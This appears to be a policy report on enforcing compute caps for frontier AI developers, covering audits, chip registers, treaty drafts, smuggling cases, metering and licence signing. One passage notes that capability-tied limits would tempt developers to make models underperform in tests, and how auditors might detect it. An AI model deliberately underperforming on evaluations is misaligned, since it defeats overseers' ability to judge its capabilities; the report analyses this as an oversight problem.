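Safety research often has mixed effects. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can help researchers notice when the model is deceiving them, but it can also be used to train a model that reasons better. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed in this way, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to classify projects because the company knows far more about them. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by counting every mixed project as capabilities. That closes a loophole but puts mixed safety research under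 the same 15% cap as product development, and a company near the cap would probably drop whichever project was less profitable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting rules, meant to make gaming harder without discouraging companies from reducing risks, but these two aims conflict when research is mixed.

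The AI Futures Project also suggests a compromise. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research, estimate how much the company's best models could gain from the results, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This measures the right thing, but auditors would have to judge what a discovery is worth instead of counting hours.

### What automatic classifiers can tell

Automatic classification can work well when nobody is trying to fool it. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips' cores and memory were. These classifiers used data from a cooperative computing centre and only had to distinguish AI training from other computing. On a frontier developer's cluster, nearly all the work is AI, so a classifier would have to separate research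 from serving customers, which is much harder.

Even 95% accuracy on that harder task would be too low to enforce a 15% cap directly. Suppose a developer uses exactly 15% of its compute for capabilities, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind of work. The classifier would count 14.25 of the 15 percentage points and wrongly add 4.25 points of other work, for a total of 18.5%. A compliant developer would appear to have exceeded the cap by almost a quarter. An auditor who knew the error rates could correct for this, but a developer could change those rates by making its research look more like customer work.

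These classifiers are less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested how accurate they remain when users try to evade them. He also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

Reviewers of Dean and Larsen's logs would have far more information, including code, datasets and many of the conversations. But the company supplies all of it, whereas an auditor could take the power readings independently. Using both would make cheating harder, because a company would have to invent a plausible record and also make the chips' power use and traffic match it.

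### Objections and replies

The loopholes above support Leicht's view that input limits are easy to game. He also worries that politicians who want to slow AI down quickly will choose a blunt version, such as ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. He prefers to combine input limits with safety gates and speed limits, in sequence.

Lifland replies that the other kinds of limits need the same records. If a rule forbids a company from using its newest model for research, for example, the company could break it on chips that the auditor doesn't monitor, or present the research as customer work. This is a good argument for building the audit whatever form the rules take. But it only partly answers Leicht, because a compute cap also requires someone to decide the purpose of every large job, which a safety test of a finished model doesn't.

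Lifland would also rather limit research than delay only large training runs. During such a delay, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in capability. A cap on all capabilities compute also slows the experiments that produce these algorithms.

A more serious weakness, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that most of the delay from a constant percentage limit comes while models are still relatively weak. The delay would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and could also help with safety research. Regulators could tighten the limit as measured capabilities rise, but a developer would then have a reason to make its models underperform in tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research.

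In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They also want to avoid a regulatory apparatus that could easily be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, would reallocate compute only once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, with some of it going to inference and new applications. The AI Futures Project replies that a fixed percentage leaves governments less room for abuse than most alternatives, because the same percentage applies to all frontier companies and a bribe to ignore a violation is easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk.

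ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead over China but probably not eliminate it, although many critics expect China to overtake the US if American developers slow down. The article uses an IFP estimate that the top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs make up about half of that gap by copying American models, mostly by training on their answers. If every halving of the compute ratio shortens the lead by the same amount, cutting US capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4 would remove about 7 of the 13 months. China would also have fewer new American models to learn from, which would offset some of the US loss.

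Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US compute advantage lower, at nine to one. The same cut would reduce it to about two to one if Chinese developers didn't also slow down. The lead would shrink further if export controls failed or China pooled its chips. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing down without China could gain a year at most.

Developers that agreed on a cap among themselves could also break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The firm therefore thinks government involvement is important, and possibly a new exemption as well. A government-imposed cap would largely avoid this problem but take longer to introduce than a voluntary one.

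### From a disclosure to a pre-paid limit

A disclosure every two weeks reports compute that the developer has already used. If the example developer used its whole cluster for capabilities research for 14 days, it would use 3.36 million GPU-hours before the first disclosure, which is more than a 15% cap would allow in 90 days.

To turn the cap into a pre-paid limit, the issuer would first replace the percentage with a fixed number of GPU-hours. For the example cluster, this would be 3.24 million GPU-hours for 90 days, issued in monthly instalments of 1.08 million. If the developer bought another 5,000 chips, a 15% share would grow by half, but the pre-paid amount would stay the same until the issuer changed it.

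The developer would also have to declare each job's purpose before it starts. A scheduler such as Slurm can keep separate accounts, so capabilities jobs could draw on the pre-paid research balance, and jobs serving customers could use another account with a higher limit or no limit. When the research balance ran out, the scheduler would refuse new capabilities jobs and the chatbot would stay online. Someone other than the developer would have to control the scheduler's limits.

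A false declaration would still get a job past the scheduler. The auditor would review the logs afterwards, as Dean and Larsen propose, and deduct any mislabelled hours from the next instalment, perhaps with a penalty. The auditor would also compare the ledger with a meter that counts all chip time regardless of purpose. Over two weeks, the example cluster provides 3.36 million GPU-hours. If the research, customer and idle hours in the ledger added up to only 3.1 million, the developer would have to explain the missing 260,000.

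If a developer later trains on answers it generated for customers, the compute used to produce them needs to be charged to its research balance at that point. For example, if the developer wanted to train in June on answers from January, the ledwould take the GPU-hours already logged for each batch of those answers and deduct them from the June research balance before the scheduler released the training job. If too little credit remained, the developer would have to use fewer of the answers or wait for the next instalment.

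## Compute outside the meter: chip registers and treaty proposals

A developer could stay within its allocation on every metered chip and still train a forbidden model on chips the issuer doesn't know about. The issuer therefore needs both meters and an inventory of chips to enforce a quota.

Lifland argues that other limits on AI research need the same records as a compute cap, and thinks nearly all of them need this inventory too. Suppose a law lets companies train large models only after they have introduced certain safeguards. If a company misses the deadline for introducing them, regulators have to make sure it isn't training such a model in any of its data centres. The company could also switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland makes an exception for extreme measures such as shutting down all the chips, but even then inspectors would have to know where the chips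 were.

### A treaty built on a register

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with such an inventory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions. The treaty's numbers are the researchers' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

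The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP, because many of these models are public and nobody can withdraw them. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP need no approval, but larger permitted runs need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who can examine the code and data.

These limits are very low compared with current practice. Frontier models reportedly take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a thousand times the ban threshold. The example cluster of 10,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, would pass 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes and 10²⁴ in less than three days. The limits apply to each run separately, so they aren't an allocation, but an issuer could use the same register to enforce one.

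The register covers any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second or work on a job together. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building.

Each country would have 120 days to find these groups, bring them into declared facilities and submit a list of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't remove a chip from the register by claiming it had failed.

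Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues want this consolidation because today's chips lack the security features for remote control. They estimate that adding them to existing chips could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. This is a good reason to build the register before the meters. They point out that owners whose chips nobody has located could decline a firmware update.

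### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters, along with their approximate power use, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, network and cooling. The last column gives the draft's assessment of how easily governments could find each cluster.

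| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Can governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 140 megawatts | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 14 megawatts | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 140 kilowatts | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 22 kilowatts | Very difficult |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying. They are large enough to complete a banned run within months, but use no more power than many commercial buildings. Domestic authorities would have to find them through sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with technicians. That might work in a country that wants to comply, but a government that wanted a secret project could steer its investigators away from it.

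Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which countries declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but would give governments more time to hide smaller clusters.

Better algorithms would make the search harder every year. If efficiency triples annually, as Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to look for groups of about five H100s after one year and about two after the second to keep the same control over capabilities. After three years, even a single H100 would be over the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and harder to verify.

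### The "pause button" and its missing parts

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a broader system called a "Compute Pause Button". An international body would set FLOP quotas, chips would need licences to keep running, and a global register would record production and sales. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and a second database would track its owners, location and declared use. If one laboratory's chip reported from another region, the system would alert inspectors.

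| Part | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls | In force in the US and some allied countries |
| Identity checks on large customers | US suppliers must make some checks on overseas data centres |
| Register of chips and their owners | No global register, but Nvidia tracks some chips |
| Limits on connections between chips | Possible with slower cables, but no known use as a limit on training |
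| Chip licences and FLOP caps | No known working system for AI chips |
| Encryption that prevents unauthorised use of a trained model | Research, with estimates of 1–5 years |
| Production quotas | None known for AI chips |

The parts already in use affect who can get chips, while the parts that would limit how owners use those chips are mostly still designs. The proposal also depends on an institution that doesn't exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say they don't assume the political will or technical maturity for it.

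Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests letting only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI import the most advanced chips, which would give countries an incentive to join the proposed regime. A register of numbered chips would come first, followed by random audits and later by controls in the hardware. The incentive is strong for countries that depend on imported chips, but it would weaken if China learned to make enough advanced chips.

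### Factory records and physical checks

A register can reveal missing chips in the same way that a postage meter's two registers reveal false credit:

chips made = chips registered + chips destroyed + chips missing

If factories had made a million chips, the register listed 980,000, and certificates showed that 5,000 more had been destroyed, inspectors would have to look for the remaining 15,000, enough for one and a half example clusters. The calculation is easiest for new chips because so few factories make them. For chips already sold, investigators would have to trace each one through its resales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the US, some of which leased or resold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The original sales records would show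 only an American buyer.

An on-site count of machines isn't enough either. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China. The FBI says they set up bogus equipment to pass inventory audits, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Dummy servers can fool an inspector, but they can't sign a fresh nonce with a real chip's private key. Auditors should therefore request attestations from a random sample of chips as well as count the servers.

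Belfield mentions a related check for idle chips, in which an auditor sends a random chip a cryptographic challenge. If the answer arrives late, the chip may be busy with undeclared training. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. Under a compute allocation, this check could test whether the chips a developer reports as idle are actually idle.

Employees may know about chips that appear in no record. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports. The bill still needed House approval. A similar reward for reporting unmetered compute could be very effective against a large developer, because its researchers would have to know about the extra chips to use them.

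### Location checks

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate chips, since the signals often don't reach inside a data centre and an owner can fake them. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* describes an alternative in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, someone would have to extract the chip's private key and leave a copy near the server.

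Nvidia already has a tool for this, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November that "neoclouds" (cloud companies specialising in AI chips) outside the US must install it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool works on H100s but offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

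The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to use in Southeast Asia. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties. A location check can't show who is using a chip, so it doesn't solve the problem of chips rented from abroad.

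Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but the bill hadn't yet passed. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Act would create part of a register for exported chips, but a domestic allocation would also require registering chips that stay in the United States.

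### What a power bill can show

Electricity use gives an issuer a check that doesn't depend on the chips' own reports. If E is the energy a site uses and p the power per chip, then

chip-hours ≈ E / p

Suppose the example cluster's site draws a steady 14 megawatts for 30 days, which comes to 10.1 million kilowatt-hours. The power per chip isn't known exactly because it depends on the workload, the cooling and the other equipment in the building. If it is between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the site has provided between 6.3 and 8.4 million GPU-hours.

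If the meters report the full monthly instalment of 7.2 million GPU-hours, the power bill is consistent with them. If they report 5 million, at least 1.3 million GPU-hours are unexplained, and the issuer should send an inspector. But a developer could also report 7.2 million and hide another 1.2 million, the output of nearly 1,700 chips running all month, without leaving the range.

The issuer could narrow the range by measuring power at each rack and testing how much power a known number of chips uses. It would still need the meters, because newer chips do more computation with the same energy, and idle chips use some of it. A power reading also arrives after the energy has been used and can't stop a job when credit runs out.

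Power and heat are more useful for finding undeclared sites. A data centre with its own generators may not appear in the grid company's records, but nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, which thermal cameras on satellites or aircraft may detect. The draft treaty allows countries to use thermal images for verification. These images work best for large, isolated sites, and a hundred chips in an office block or factory would be much harder to notice.

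### How many chips do smugglers move?

Recent prosecutions give a rough idea of how many chips can escape controls. These are allegations about particular cases, and most are described by the value of the hardware instead of the number of chips. In one, a California man allegedly smuggled servers worth $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one of his orders was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. With eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, and the table uses this price to convert the other values to chip counts.

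| Case or claim | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case, March 2026 | At least $510 million diverted, out of $2.5 billion in orders | 14,500 |
| Taiwanese case, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | 1,040 |
| California case, October 2026 | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Claim by a US senator's office | At least eight networks with deals above $100 million each | 23,000 |

The Taiwanese defendants include an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the "central figure" in the scheme (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds sponsored the whistleblower bill, so his office had a reason to stress the problem.

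These numbers can't be added together, because the eight networks may include some of the prosecuted cases. Newer chips cost more than H100s, so the same money would buy fewer of them, though each would be faster. The cases also exclude smugglers who haven't been caught. Liberal.gr reported in May 2025 that tens of thousands of chips evade US controls every year, which is plausible given the size of these cases, but the true number could be considerably higher.

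Smuggling chips to China also differs from evading a quota, because the smugglers sold to buyers who couldn't get the chips legally, whereas a developer with an allocation can buy chips but has to hide the extra ones from the issuer. The smuggling cases are most relevant to a treaty, which would have to control both kinds of buyer.

### How much hidden compute would defeat a quota?

The stricter the quota, the fewer hidden chips a developer would need to double it. Doubling the example cluster's whole allocation would take 10,000 hidden chips, but doubling the 3.24 million GPU-hours that a 15% research cap allows would take only 1,500. The 14,500 chips in the Super Micro case could provide 31 million GPU-hours in 90 days, almost ten times the research quota.

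How much a leak of this size matters also depends on what the quota is meant to prevent. At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty, 14,500 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 hours, so the leak would defeat a strict ban on training. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them more than two years, by which time the frontier would probably have advanced, so the leak might be tolerable in a scheme that only tries to slow the largest developers.

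Whether regulators can ignore old chips depends on what they are trying to prevent. Some argue that they can, because new chips will soon provide most of the world's compute. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are right about a fixed limit on training, since the same old chips can still exceed it however many new ones are made. The share matters more if the aim is to keep one developer from getting far ahead of others.

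### Training across many small sites

A limit on cluster size is based on the assumption that large training runs need many chips close together. Normally, the chips exchange corrections to the model's parameters after every step. If the chips were split between sites, each site would have to send about 160 gigabytes per step for a model with 80 billion parameters and two bytes per correction. This would take 51 seconds at the draft treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second. If the arithmetic for each step took 10 seconds, the chips would be working only 16% of the time.

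Newer methods exchange much less data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with comparable results. The exchange in the example would then take half a second, and the chips would be working 95% of the time. The draft's memory limit would still help, because a model too large for one group of chips would have to be split between sites, which requires more communication. Training often needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes in a group of 16 H100s would hold a model of about 80 billion parameters.

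A developer could place 16 H100s at each of 50 sites, a total of 800 chips worth about $25 million. If the distance between sites did not slow the computation, the developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The draft forbids linking small groups of chips like this, but each site would use only about 22 kilowatts and would look legal on its own. Inspectors would have to find the connection through purchases, network traffic or an informant.

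Meters on individual chips handle dispersed chips better than limits on cluster size do, because every chip uses up credit while it runs, wherever the others are. If new chips needed a licence to work, small groups of them couldn't escape the count by staying unregistered. The draft treaty requires countries to make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, because Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be left over once the clusters are registered. A licence issuer would have to register every new chip anyway, so the main gap would be chips already sold without a meter.

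## Who holds the keys, runs the meter and audits it

In the examples so far, the issuer decides how much compute a developer gets, signs the licences, keeps the ledger and checks the readings. In practice, several organisations would probably share these jobs. How they divide them matters, because someone who can both issue credit and edit the records can hide a fraud like the one at Eskom.

### Five roles and five candidates

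The work consists of setting the allocation, signing the credit, making the meter, operating it and auditing the result. Operating the meter includes collecting its readings and keeping the ledger. The table compares five kinds of organisation that could take on these roles.

| Organisation | What it can see | Why it might accept a wrong count | How it could abuse its position |
|---|---|---|---|
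| Chipmaker | How the chip and firmware work, and who first bought the chip | Loose limits sell more chips | Signing firmware that ignores the meter |
| Cloud provider | Hours and power use of every chip it rents out | It earns more from heavy use | Favouring its own AI projects, or spying on a competitor's |
| National regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may want its own country's developers to lead | Cutting off a company for political reasons |
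| International body | Whatever its members let it inspect | Members may protect their own developers | Blocking renewal for one country |
| Private auditor | Whatever its contract allows | It wants the developer to hire it again | Leaking secrets or overlooking an overrun |

Only a government or a treaty body could set binding allocations for all developers. A chipmaker or cloud provider would be rationing its own customers, and sometimes its competitors. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) advises against letting chipmakers decide on licences, partly because fear of bad publicity might stop them from refusing a customer.

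A US regulator might lack the legal power too. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so an agency would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers act doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs, and according to the comment, nobody has ever used either law to slow a technology. A blog comment is weak evidence on a legal question, but lawyers have raised similar doubts about the government's authority over rented compute. A new law would give a US allocation a much firmer legal basis.

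The signer should do little more than confirm that an approved allocation exists and release credit up to that amount. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute the signed licences from servers they already run. A chipmaker could delay a licence but couldn't change the signed amount.

Chipmakers have to help make the meter, because only they can change their circuits or sign their firmware. They have little commercial reason to make it accurate, but governments have some leverage over them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule on remote access also requires a licence for certain transfers by chip factories if the chip's designer isn't "approved" or "authorized". A government could require a certified meter for approval. That requirement might cover even a company like Google, which designs chips for its own use but relies on outside factories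 to make them.

A cloud provider is the obvious party to run the meter on the chips it rents out. When a developer owns the data centre, the chips could sign their readings and send them to a ledger that someone else keeps. The auditor should have no other role, so that it does not check its own work.

### Two signatures out of three

If a single key signed every licence, a thief could use it to create unlimited credit, and its lawful holder could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Petrie therefore suggests that several regulators, or a fixed fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence.

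The chip could check several separate signatures, or the authorities could share one key. For example, suppose the key is the number 7. A trusted computer picks a line whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three authorities its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key from its height at x = 0, but one authority alone has only one point, which is compatible with every possible key. Real systems use far larger numbers, and the authorities can produce a signature together without assembling the key. The chip then checks one ordinary signature, so its circuits don't need to grow.

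If there are n authorities and t of them must sign, then

keys needed for false credit = t

refusals needed to block renewal = n − t + 1

Each extra required signature makes theft harder but blocking easier. The table assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, that each authority has a 5% chance of refusing or being unable to sign, and that these events are independent.

| Rule | Keys a thief needs | Refusals needed to block | Chance of false credit | Chance of a block |
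|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring signatures from two of three authorities is safer than relying on one. No authority can create credit alone, and none can shut down the chips by refusing to sign, because the other two can still sign. But this protection depends on the authorities being independent, since three agencies that answer to the same president might all refuse on the same day.

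In larger groups, a minority can block renewal. If nine regulators used Petrie's two-thirds rule, six would have to sign, so four could stop the chips even if the other five wanted to renew. The draft treaty on superintelligence gives the United States and China a veto each. If the same rule applied to licences, either country could shut down the other's data centres by not signing.

An issuer could reduce this danger by requiring more signatures for some decisions than for others. For example, two of three authorities could renew an existing allocation, while an increase would need all three. The authorities could also sign a reserve allocation in advance and leave it with a court, which would release it if they later failed to agree. A reserve of 2.9 million GPU-hours would run 4,000 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips for 30 days. The developer could then keep serving customers during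 the dispute, although it could also use the reserve for training unless someone checked.

Joint signing is only useful if each authority checks what it signs. With metering circuits built into the chips, the example cluster could need 230 licences a second, too many for officials to read. They could instead approve the total for each instalment, such as 7.2 million GPU-hours. Hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key, would then sign licences up to that total. But if all three authorities copied the total from the same database, a fraudster who altered that database would get three genuine signatures.

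Losing the keys could be as harmful as having them stolen. In the built-in design, the manufacturer wires the public key into the chip. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the private key would therefore disable the chips permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, but separate keys limit how many chips one stolen key affects.

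In the firmware design, the chipmaker also has a firmware-signing key that can defeat all the other keys. Anyone who obtained it, or bribed an employee who could use it, could make firmware without the meter look genuine. The chip should therefore require a second signature on its metering firmware, from a body that has tested it.

### How states certify pumps and scales

Governments already supervise millions of meters they don't own. Petrol stations own their pumps and shops their scales, but the law determines how accurate those devices must be. This kind of regulation is called legal metrology.

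A fuel pump manufacturer first submits a new model to an approved laboratory, which tests it under different conditions. If it passes, the authorities issue a type approval. An inspector or licensed technician then checks each pump before it enters service and seals the parts that adjust the measurement. Inspectors later return to pump fuel into a certified measuring can and compare the volume with the pump's display. In the United States, the usual tolerance for a pump in service is 6 cubic inches in a 5-gallon test, or about 0.5%. On the example allocation of 21.6 million GPU-hours, an error of that size would be 108,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 hours of computing on the whole cluster.

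Electronic fuel pumps may have a counter in place of a wire seal. The counter goes up by one whenever someone changes a setting that affects the measurement, and the inspector compares it with the number from the previous visit. A chip could keep the same kind of counter for changes to its meter. European guidance lets manufacturers separate the measuring software from the rest, so that they can update the rest without a new approval. This separation would suit AI chips, whose firmware changes often.

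To test the meters, an inspector could run a known job on 100 randomly chosen chips for an hour and confirm that their readings rose by 100 GPU-hours in total. A developer might try to make the meters accurate only during tests, so the test job should resemble normal work.

Regulators would need to inspect chip meters more often and less predictably than fuel pumps, because they would get less help from customers. A driver who pays for 40 litres and gets 35 may notice and complain. But if a chip's meter undercounts, the developer benefits, and the people who lose, such as its competitors, can't see the display. Regulators would also need laboratories with expertise in AI chips.

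### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The quoted report includes no technical evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia denied the claim in a statement published in English and Chinese, and urged US policymakers not to require such controls.

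Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are in MRI scanners and systems that track aircraft, so a shutdown by an attacker could kill people. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It prefers optional software that the customer controls.

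Part of this argument concerns secret controls, whereas a compute allocation would be public, so every buyer would know about the cut-off. But buyers could know about it without consenting to it, and most developers would probably not choose such a chip. The cut-off could at least be limited to chips sold for AI data centres, so that it wouldn't affect scanners and radar systems.

The danger of a single point of failure is harder to dismiss. In Petrie's designs, nobody can send a chip an "off" command, because the chip stops only when its credit runs out and no new licence arrives. To stop the chips, a hacker would have to keep the signing service down until their current licences ran out. Petrie suggests that technicians could deliver new licences on storage devices if the network failed. Joint signing would force the hacker to disable at least two of three authorities. However the keys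 were arranged, a mistake in the metering circuits could still stop every chip of the same model at once.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 while keeping copies of the keys. The government split each key between two agencies, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that neither could decrypt messages alone. This did little to reassure critics, since both agencies belonged to the same administration. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge a 16-bit checksum and encrypt messages without giving the government a usable key. As with this flaw, the main danger for a compute meter is that users will escape control, not that outsiders will seize it.

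The H20 dispute shows that foreign governments may have little trust in a chip that the US government could switch off. China summoned Nvidia merely because it suspected the H20 had such a switch, so Nvidia would probably lose foreign customers if its chips really had one and the US held the keys. A buyer's government could hold one of the keys, or the US could require meters only on chips used domestically. But if Nvidia sold chips without meters abroad, American developers might get unmetered compute from some of them.

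### How quickly a government can act

Even an honest government might use a cut-off too hastily. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department caused Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes a private letter that barred foreigners, including those in the United States, from using the model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't easily verify who its users were, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

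The letter apparently followed a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about ways to get around the model's safeguards. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons at the time. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on chip controls, told ChinaTalk that AI at this level needs regulation, but he called the administration's moves reactive and fairly chaotic.

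This supports the fear that a government would use a compute cut-off for political ends or on thin evidence. But it also shows that a government doesn't need special chips to stop a model within a day. Refusing to sign 6.8-day licences would take up to a week to stop the example cluster, and under joint signing one agency couldn't stop it alone. A cut-off would have wider effects than the letter, though, because the letter restricted access to one model, while a cluster without credit can't run any. The developer would also have little time to go to court. A law creating a cut-off could require the authorities to publish their reasons, and let a judge restore credit while the case was pending.

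### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest the United States has come to requiring security features for AI chips by law, though it wouldn't introduce a cut-off. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). As of early December, it was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that negotiators had made only minimal changes to it, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

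The final text was not yet public, but the bill's sponsor had offered a detailed version in June. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced data-centre chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. It could consist of periodic inspections, regular confirmation by a reliable company that no chips are missing, or software that checks the chip's location. The Department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

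If the president signed this version at the end of 2026, the Department would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress and until the end of 2027 to issue final rules. It would then have another year to consider stronger mechanisms and could take until the end of 2030 to require them. The Department could waive any requirement that put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an earlier version of the bill for these long deadlines and for its reference to "periodic" inspections. If a data centre knows when inspectors are coming, it can move evidence elsewhere first. But the bill wouldn't prevent the Department from choosing surprise inspections.

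The June version would do little for a domestic allocation. It doesn't direct the Department to require a kill switch or location checks that need new hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. But the Department's study of stronger mechanisms would include ways to prevent unauthorised use.

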